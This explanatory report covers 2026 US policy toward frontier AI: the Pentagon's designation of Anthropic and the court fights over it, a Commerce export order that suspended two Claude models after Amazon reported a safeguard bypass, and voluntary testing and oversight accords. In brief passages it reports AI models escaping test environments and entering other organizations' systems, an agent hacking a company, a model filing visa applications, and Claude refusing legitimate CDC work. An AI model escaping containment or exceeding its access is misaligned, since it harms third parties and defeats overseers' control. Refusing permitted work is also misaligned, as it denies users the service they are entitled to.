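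The ruling did not require the Pentagon to buy Claude, and Lin wrote that the Pentagon could choose any AI vendor. Lawfare had made the same point during the case. Officials could end a contract for convenience, decline to renew it, tell a main contractor not to use Anthropic on a particular job, or, in an extreme case, try to debar the company through the usual process. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

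### The D.C. Circuit ruling

On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the § 4713 designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. They read "any person" and "manipulate" broadly. Anthropic deliberately trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and in their view this counts as manipulating the product in a way that may deny the Pentagon its use. They accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

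The majority noted that Anthropic's restrictions had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users more than once. Lin's account of a 2025 incident seems to weaken this evidence. Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. The incident shows that a model can refuse legitimate government work, but it is little evidence of how Claude Gov, the version Anthropic made for government users, behaves.

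Katsas also responded to the evidence that Anthropic cannot reach an installed model. He argued that the Pentagon will need new versions, because it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", and that Anthropic shapes each version through training. This is a more plausible concern than a remote off switch. Testing before installation reduces the risk, but no test can cover every situation in a war, and a model might refuse only in a rare one. Every other company's models carry the same risk, but Anthropic differed in that it had told the Pentagon which uses it opposed.

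The majority rejected Anthropic's other objections as well:

- On less intrusive measures, it held that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of examining every contractor's possible uses of Claude.
- On notice, it held that any failure to warn Anthropic in advance was harmless, because the company later received the Pentagon's reasons, replied to them and lost its request for reconsideration on June 3.
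- On free speech, it agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected and that the exclusion was a serious adverse action, but found no link between them.

The extract in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) shows that the free speech finding depended on the order of events. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the Pentagon still awarded it a contract in July 2025. Amodei published an essay in January 2026 calling for limits on AI weapons, and the Pentagon kept negotiating. It acted against the company only after Amodei refused the contract term. Lin read Hegseth's attack on the company's "arrogance" as evidence of a wish to punish criticism, while Katsas wrote that such rhetoric is seldom a sound basis for judging whether an official action is lawful.

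The two rulings conflict less than they appear to. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about § 3252, since that law has a narrower definition. Lin was also judging much broader actions. A refused contract term is a good explanation for the Pentagon's decision to leave a supplier, but a poor one for making the Treasury stop using Claude or forbidding contractors to do unrelated business with Anthropic. The order of events therefore supports the D.C. Circuit's finding on the exclusion from Pentagon work, but does much less to justify the orders Lin blocked.

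Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the surrounding words, which include "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and so covers only subversive and deceptive acts. By the same reasoning, a rule against stealing, forging or otherwise altering documents would not cover an editor who openly corrects one. Henderson concluded that Congress did not intend the law to reach a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits that the government dislikes, so she did not need to decide the free speech claim. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to different threats.

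On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Its lawyers argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that the company had received less protection than alleged foreign terrorist organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November, with no settlement on the court's docket. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

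### A supplier's veto and a supplier's right to refuse

The Pentagon's best argument is that commanders must know before an operation whether their equipment will work. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders offered at a December 2025 meeting to consider exceptions to their limits if officials called them in real time. The company may have meant this as a concession, but an officer facing an incoming attack cannot wait for an executive to answer the phone. A supplier can also cause harm without ever intervening, if soldiers hesitate to rely on its product.

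There is also a democratic argument. Voters elect the president and Congress, who decide what the military may do, but they don't elect Anthropic's directors. If every leading developer insisted on the same exclusions, a few companies would in effect make American military policy. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the court majority's view that "the President and the Secretary of War" must balance the competing risks.

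These arguments justify buying from another supplier, but they do not show that a supplier with unwelcome terms is a security threat. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors, so Anthropic could not block a military operation for long by refusing. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Such a refusal would be a more serious problem if only one company could provide a model the military needed, or if replacing it took years.

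Anthropic's best argument is that a manufacturer often knows the limits of its product better than the customer does. A company that makes a drone for photography can reasonably refuse to sell it for carrying passengers, even if no law forbids that use. The argument is strongest for autonomous weapons, where Anthropic's objection was mainly about reliability. It is weaker for surveillance, where the company also made a political judgement that the law is out of date. But businesses may normally decline work for political reasons too, and if a government can punish them for doing so, its power extends well beyond procurement.

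Henderson warned that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk designation itself. Four technology trade associations filed a brief supporting Anthropic. After the ruling, one of them, CCIA, argued in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision had widened the range of activities that count as a supply chain risk and left contractors less certain of their position.

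### What rival companies accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban on Anthropic. The contract language OpenAI published allows the Pentagon to use its models for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons independently where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI later added a clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. xAI had accepted the "all lawful uses" standard for classified systems a few days before Anthropic's deadline.

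OpenAI's limits on weapons largely restate rules the Pentagon already had, while Anthropic wanted a prohibition that went beyond them. In a leaked internal message, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". OpenAI could answer that a company must remain a Pentagon supplier to influence how the military uses AI. Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in their personal capacities, supported Anthropic in court.

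Hegseth's January policy requires the same clause in every new AI contract, so a company that wants military work has to accept it or persuade officials to make an exception. The Pentagon obtained the terms it wanted from Anthropic's competitors without compelling any of them.

### Whether the state could compel Anthropic

Anthropic kept both exclusions despite pressure from the Pentagon, but it lost its military business. It had removed most of its other restrictions during the negotiations, before Hegseth made any threat.

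The government came closest to forcing Anthropic to work for it during the phase-out. Hegseth said Anthropic would continue to serve the Pentagon for up to six months, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help. Anthropic had already offered to help with the transition, so no court had to decide whether officials could force it to keep supplying the Pentagon, which had just called it a threat.

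Exclusion can still pressure a company to agree, and the pressure grows with the company's dependence on government business. Anthropic could afford to refuse, and its November listing went ahead while the D.C. Circuit's ruling against it was still in force. A developer that earned half its revenue from the military might have had to accept the Pentagon's terms or close.

The courts have left the Pentagon free to stop buying from a company that refuses its terms. For now, the Pentagon can also exclude that company from its contractors' military work under § 4713, although the full D.C. Circuit may change this. Neither court ruled on whether the Defense Production Act could force a developer to supply a model on the government's terms, because Hegseth never invoked it. In June 2026, the government did override one of Anthropic's decisions, but it used its power over exports to do so.

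## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreigner use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. The restriction lasted 18 days. It was the first known case of the US government using export controls to regulate a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

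### From launch to return

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 9. They share one underlying model but have different safeguards. Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic supplied it only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organizations look for weaknesses in their own systems. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the public version, Fable 5, came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests likely to help an attacker.

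Officials were already worried about who had access to Mythos. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes a list of 111 trusted organizations, many of them abroad, that the administration had approved. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had told officials the launch date several times and heard no objection, a source close to the company said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

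On June 11, Amazon told senior officials that its researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Officials spent hours the next day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m. they gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, according to an Anthropic source, and did not explain the threat. Anthropic let the deadline pass. The Commerce Department's formal order arrived by letter at 5:21 p.m., and Anthropic complied, taking the models offline by about 10 p.m. Axios places the 90-minute deadline before the formal order, though some accounts attach it to the letter.

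Anthropic sent senior engineers to Washington that weekend, but by June 16 the talks had stalled. On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models.

| Date | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | The public, worldwide | Selected Glasswing partners |
| June 12, 10 p.m. | No customers | No customers |
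| June 26 | No customers | Approved US organizations, including their foreign staff |
| July 1 | The public, with stricter safeguards | The approved organizations, with others to follow |

### A licence requirement for a single company

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses, normally by publishing rules that apply to every exporter. It can also send one company an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies the company that a specified transaction now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation. BIS has sent such letters fairly regularly to limit sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

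Because the letter to Anthropic was secret, the first commentators had to guess its legal basis. Just Security pointed to the department's power over exports that may help someone build weapons of mass destruction. Bloomberg published the text on June 16, and it cites two other provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.
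- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

Lutnick demanded a licence for transferring the models to any country or "foreign person", wherever that person was. He threatened criminal and civil penalties and gave no reasons, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

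The words "foreign person" extended the order to people inside the United States. Under the deemed-export rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. Anthropic would need a licence before an Indian engineer in San Francisco on a work visa could use Fable 5, but not for an Indian engineer with permanent residence, because the rule treats permanent residents like citizens. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

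Anthropic had no reliable way to make this distinction in real time. An internet address shows roughly where a user is, but not the user's nationality. Many businesses had also built Claude into their own software, where foreign staff might use it without logging in to Anthropic's website. Only a total shutdown was sure to prevent mistakes, which could bring criminal penalties.

The order therefore affected Americans partly because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality. During the suspension, the company changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). If Anthropic can check nationality by the time it receives another such letter, it could exclude foreign users more easily and keep serving Americans. The government could then no longer use this kind of order to cut off American users.

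### Whether using a hosted model is an export

A user in Toronto who queries Fable 5 gets only text, and the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. Commerce therefore had to treat use of a model as delivery of the model.

BIS had previously taken the opposite view in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website. Under those opinions, letting someone abroad use software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring remote access under export controls. Mayer Brown reads the bill as evidence that BIS lacked this power. One chamber's vote is modest evidence, since legislators sometimes restate a power that an agency already has. The advisory opinions are better evidence because they are the bureau's own interpretation of its rules.

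The deemed-export rule has a similar difficulty. It applies to the "release" of technology, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access is not a release if it does not reveal the technology. The government could reply that access to a model does reveal it, because a competitor can train its own model on the answers to millions of questions, a method called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. The regulations exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from the deemed-export rule, even though a patient engineer can reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make a chat session a release.

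Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, suggests another basis for the order. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, such as equipment and software for cyberattacks. An answer containing such information might qualify as technology, and the user has clearly received it. But this would justify controls only on those answers, and Lutnick restricted all use of the models, including for help with recipes and tax forms. He also did not identify any controlled item whose development or use required the models' outputs.

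The order's geographical reach was unusual too. Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in a defined set of countries, and earlier BIS guidance applied it to AI chips that might be used for that purpose in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. The June order applied worldwide, so it covered even a Canadian law office. Mayer Brown accepts that concern about foreign military intelligence had a factual basis, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

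A challenger could also have disputed the procedure. Under section 4817, several agencies identify emerging technologies together, with a period for public comment. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in July that the letter had gone through no interagency review and needed none, according to S&P Global (2026). "Is informed" letters normally skip that review, but a challenger could have argued that section 4817 requires the agencies to agree on the technology before BIS controls it.

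The government's best argument, as Loveless puts it in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, is the more general one that export controls have always covered intangible technology as well as physical goods, and that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability for which Congress created them. This is persuasive if someone wants to send the weights to Shanghai, but much less so for a user who never receives them. Rozenshtein called the legal framework plausible at least on its face, but he wrote on June 15, before Bloomberg published the letter. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that it was on "very shaky legal ground".

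### Amazon's warning

Amazon's researchers first reported their finding to Anthropic. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, then mentioned it on June 11 during a call that White House officials had scheduled about another matter, according to sources familiar with Amazon. The officials suggested that he speak to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the danger to banks. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and told him he was concerned about the cyber capabilities of every frontier model, not just Anthropic's.

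At least five companies besides Amazon contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning, Axios reported. Kessler later told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He said that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, did this kind of assessment. Both accounts may be accurate. Officials had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, so they already knew something about them. But Lutnick's letter came about a day after Jassy's call, which left little time to check a new finding.

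By June, Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. It also supplies the chips and servers on which Claude runs and sells access to Claude to its own customers. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* called it remarkable that a major investor had in effect reported its own portfolio company to the government. The autumn share filing shows that Amazon's stake carries no general vote, but Amazon could affect what happened to Fable 5 without one because its security researchers could test the model and its chief executive had access to the Treasury secretary.

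A large cloud provider can thus influence a release without refusing to host the model. It also has reason to raise security concerns, since an attacker might use a model like Mythos against its data centres or customers. Amazon said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it does not discuss the details. It is unknown whether Jassy expected an export order. Even if he did not, a developer in Anthropic's position cannot assume that its cloud provider will keep a safety problem private.

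### How dangerous the finding was

The administration blamed Anthropic's response more than the flaw. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said officials had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and he had refused. They then issued the order reluctantly, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) quotes a senior official accusing the company of "recklessness". Another source told Axios that the government would not have acted if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or paused access.

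Anthropic replied that the finding was minor, and its later tests supported this. Weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found in the tests Amazon reported. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, said the government's response was far out of proportion to the report's contents. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argues that no AI company can make its safeguards impossible to bypass, and that withdrawing a product for a narrow failure would stop nearly all new releases. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions.

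The evidence on the finding itself favours Anthropic. If a Chinese model can produce the same result, keeping foreigners away from Fable 5 does little to prevent it. But those tests do not address officials' broader worry. Fable 5 has the abilities of Mythos 5 behind its safeguards, so a gap in those safeguards could expose more than the same gap in a weaker model. Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find a way to unlock a wide range of harmful behaviour. It relied on monitoring to catch any such method quickly, and had found none by the end of June.

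The order was badly suited to either worry. Its terms barred a Canadian hospital from using Fable 5 but not an American criminal. In practice, it also took Mythos 5 away from organizations using it to repair their own systems, and two weeks passed before some of them got it back.

Critics suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic for the Pentagon dispute. Hegseth celebrated the order, and officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other developers. Sacks denied any connection. The focus on one company is weak evidence of revenge, because officials told Axios that no other model had reached the level of Mythos. The hostility may still have made a quiet settlement harder to reach on June 12.

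Anthropic and the government agreed on more than their statements suggested. On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Amodei had proposed the same in an essay days earlier, with outside assessment of the risks and protection against political favouritism. Anthropic wanted Congress to give the state the power that Lutnick had improvised, and to limit how officials could use it.

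### The terms of the models' return

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method in more than 99 percent of cases. An older model, Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests, especially in everyday programming. After July 1 some users complained that Fable 5 was more restricted than at launch, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, it is harder to see why the government had to withdraw the model to improve them.

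According to Lutnick's letter of June 30, Anthropic committed to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. In its own announcement, Anthropic also promised to give officials expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It will also assign staff to work with the government's evaluators and provide them with computing power.

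The government also made a concession. Officials had reportedly insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible, but they settled for a fix to one bypass method and promises about the future.

Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and provides no hearing or appeal, and that the exact terms of the commitments are not public. Spencer Fane represented a company that sued over the shutdown, so it had an interest in criticising the letter, but the missing safeguards are a matter of record. Anthropic could struggle to prove that it had kept commitments whose terms only it and the department know.

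### Whether the government still has this power

For 18 days, Anthropic could not lawfully offer two finished models to foreign users without government approval, and in practice it needed that approval to offer them to anyone. The June 2 executive order had expressly ruled out mandatory licensing, but ten days later Lutnick imposed a licence requirement on one company under a different law. The speed, lack of criteria and single target suggest an emergency measure rather than a settled system. But an emergency power can affect every later release if companies believe officials will use it again.

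No court has decided whether the order was legal. Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company with staff in Canada, sued in Washington on June 23, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its authority. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Anthropic, which had sued the Pentagon in two courts in March, did not challenge the export order. It had commercial reasons to negotiate instead. Its San Francisco case took more than five months to reach a judgment, while negotiation brought Fable 5 back in under three weeks. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts decisions made under it from the usual law on judicial review of federal agencies, so challengers have narrower grounds.

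Lutnick also did not give up the legal theory that export law can cover the use of a hosted model. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he said that a licence was "no longer required" for exports of the models, including deemed exports. He based this on the risks the models "now" presented.

By early December 2026, no second order of this kind against an AI developer had become public. "Is informed" letters are confidential, so BIS may have sent others, but another worldwide shutdown would have been hard to hide. In November, BIS published a rule on remote access and described its target as advanced chips and servers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes changes concerning data centres and chip production, none of which settles whether a conversation with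 a hosted model is an export.

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July, after an OpenAI agent broke out of a test and hacked a company. The bill would let a federal cybersecurity agency order developers to install the means to slow, suspend or shut down their systems, according to CyberScoop. It would give a shutdown a clearer legal basis than export law does, although its sponsors were concerned with AI systems that escape control rather than with foreign customers.

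The threat of another letter already gives the government influence. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary route in the June 2 order. One person familiar with the events told Axios the result was a "de-facto licensing regime". On June 26, the day Lutnick partly reopened Mythos 5, OpenAI announced that it would first release GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and had shared their names with the government, which had requested the arrangement. OpenAI called it a short-term step.

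## Voluntary testing and the White House accord with six companies

On June 2, 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5, President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to give federal agencies early access to their most capable models so the agencies can examine them. Developers can decline. On September 29, Trump and executives of six companies signed an accord on how the companies should check their own models, but no law requires the companies to keep to it.

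### The June 2 order

Federal testing of frontier models began before the order. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that includes CAISI, already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to receive their major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On May 5, 2026, the administration announced similar voluntary agreements with several developers, the accounting firm EY reported. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions of their models for evaluations led by CAISI, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

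Trump had planned to sign an earlier draft of the order on May 21. He called off the signing hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump said the United States was ahead of China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", Fortune (2026) reported.

The process in the signed version, according to the text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has four steps:

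1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) consults other officials and sets a threshold of hacking ability. A model above it is a "covered frontier model". The tests that measure this ability are classified.
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building is above the threshold.
3. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
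4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

The public may wait longer than the 30 days that news reports often describe as the wait before public release, because the trusted partners get the model first. If officials use all 30 days and the partners then have exclusive access for two weeks, the public gets the model 44 days after the government did.

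Only hacking ability counts towards the threshold, so a model that could help someone make a nerve agent but was poor at hacking would fall outside the order. The Congressional Research Service also says that major developers may decline to take part and that the review may be too short to find the risks.

The Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA lead the design of the scheme and need only consult the Commerce Department. The NSA decides which models count as dangerous, and it is also a customer for frontier models, which it uses in its own work.

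The order's clause on licensing is narrower than officials have suggested. It provides that nothing in its section of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It does not forbid agencies from creating one under other laws, and a later clause preserves their existing legal powers. Another clause prevents anyone from enforcing the order against the government in court. Lutnick's export letter to Anthropic was therefore consistent with the order's wording, if not with its spirit, and Anthropic could not have used the order to challenge it.

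The agencies had until August 1 to design the scheme. On August 4, companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic went to Washington to review a draft that the White House did not plan to publish (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

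Officials have good reason to keep the test questions secret. Otherwise, developers could train their models on them, and attackers could learn which abilities worry the NSA most. These risks do not justify hiding the procedure, because publishing who decides, how long a review takes and how a developer can dispute the result would not reveal any of the questions.

### The GPT-5.6 preview

The government reviewed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before the scheme existed. In June, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to offer the model at first only to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

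OpenAI had not originally planned to restrict access, according to a Politico report cited in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Readies GPT-5.6 Launch as White House Lifts Restriction Request*. Its internal safety rules did not clearly require a restriction either. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that Sol, the strongest version, stayed below the company's "Cyber Critical" threshold. Sol found bugs in the software behind the Chrome and Firefox browsers and some building blocks of an attack, but it did not produce a complete working attack on its own. But OpenAI also cited uncertainty about what the model could do in other hands as a reason for releasing it in phases.

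The preview began on June 26 with about 20 partners, according to Quartz (2026). *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI sent officials the names of customers and received feedback on them. Meanwhile, CAISI ran further safety tests and met OpenAI's engineers, according to Noqta (2026). The tests covered hacking and also biological safeguards, which were outside the subject of the June order.

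OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, 13 days after the preview began. Altman said the company had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration, and called the government's technical capabilities "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

Both sides called the arrangement voluntary. A White House official quoted in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) said that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model. OpenAI began discussing the release with officials before the Fable 5 shutdown, so fear of a similar order cannot explain all of its cooperation.

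Government pressure probably explains some of OpenAI's compliance. Altman spoke to Lutnick on June 24, while both Anthropic models were still offline. Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved GPT-5.6, and he warned Altman not to release it without that approval, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos*. OpenAI complied but objected publicly to the process, writing that this kind of government access should not become "the long-term default".

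Unlike a licensing requirement, this arrangement left OpenAI legally free to release the model to everyone on June 26, but doing so would have risked an export order like Anthropic's. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, described the wider system in Fortune as an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. Officials obtained a delay, influence over the customer list and changes before the public launch, and they never had to defend a legal order.

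Other companies have adopted the practice. Google said on July 21 that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before releasing it, according to Forlini.

### The accord's four layers

By September, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organizations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after Trump's preferred term for AI, was a response to these incidents.

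*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. The White House now gives Musk's company as SpaceX, xAI's parent. Microsoft, which had agreed to CAISI testing in May, is not among the six.

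The accord contained no dates. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies agreed on some dates at a December 3 meeting with the administration's AI task force.

| Layer | Task | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, and keep it from entering other systems in unintended ways | Roadmap by December 31, 2026; minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027 |
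| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form by December 31, 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire by December 31, 2026; no date for finishing the work |
| Independent committee of the board | Receive reports from the teams and auditors, and make sure the company fixes problems | Aim to meet by January 31, 2027 |

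The companies have to hire auditors a month before their internal minimum standards are due. An auditor can check whether Meta follows its own rules, but that check would not show whether the rules are strict enough. The board committee may also hold its first meeting before the standards are complete, and the promise to hold that meeting is weaker than the others. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House wording, under which each company "will aim to" have the committee meet by the end of January.

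A committee's independence also depends on who elects the board. Zuckerberg can replace Meta directors who resist him. A committee at Anthropic answers partly to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so it could oppose the chief executive with less fear of removal.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". A company that announced an audit and never held one might face claims that it had misled customers or investors, but nobody could sue it simply for breaking the accord.

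The task force lets the administration keep asking the companies about their promises. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, is one of the vice chairs. According to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026), the task force took its first "action" in October, after an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications. A company that ignores the accord will therefore have to explain itself to officials who also influence its contracts and its relations with the intelligence agencies.

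### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two of the signatories had given outsiders access before the December deadlines. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. In mid-November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

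| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organization |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto reports | They publish independently |
| What the company can do | Require narrow redactions | Redact confidential information and request delays |

METR's access at Anthropic appears broader. An evaluator who can look around like an employee may find problems that nobody thought to include in an agreed scope. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish. OpenAI has let in more organizations, so it depends less on the judgement of any one of them.

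Earlier reviews show what this kind of access adds. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* assesses part of an Anthropic risk report from February 2026. METR drew on a version of the report with five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public one, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. It tried to mark where its conclusions relied on evidence the public cannot see, so that readers would know where they had to trust METR.

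METR's staff at Anthropic have less power than bank examiners, who work for a regulator that can fine a bank or restrict its business. METR's staff are there by agreement with the company and cannot stop a release. Their main influence comes from being able to publish a critical report that Anthropic cannot block.

### A dangerous finding a week before launch

Suppose a developer plans to release a model to the public. A week before the release, a test shows that the model can break into hospital networks without human help. The managers believe they can fix the problem after launch and want to keep the date.

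| Arrangement | Who learns of the finding? | Who can delay the release? |
|---|---|---|
| June 2 order | Federal agencies, if the developer gave them access or informs them | The developer; officials can only ask |
| CAISI agreement | CAISI, if it ran the test or the developer shares the result | The developer; CAISI can only advise |
| Accord | The internal team, the auditor and the board committee | Managers, or directors who overrule them |
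| Embedded evaluators | The evaluators, if their access extends to the test | The developer; evaluators can warn it and later publish |
| Export-control letter | The Commerce Department, from any source | The department, at least for foreign users |
| A licensing law | The licensing agency | The agency, by refusing a licence |

Under the accord, the internal team's finding should go to the board committee. The committee must make sure the company fixes the problem, but the full board determines its power to postpone a launch. OpenAI has a stronger check because its foundation's safety committee can halt a release. At Anthropic, the directors would have to step in, and a week is a short time to do so.

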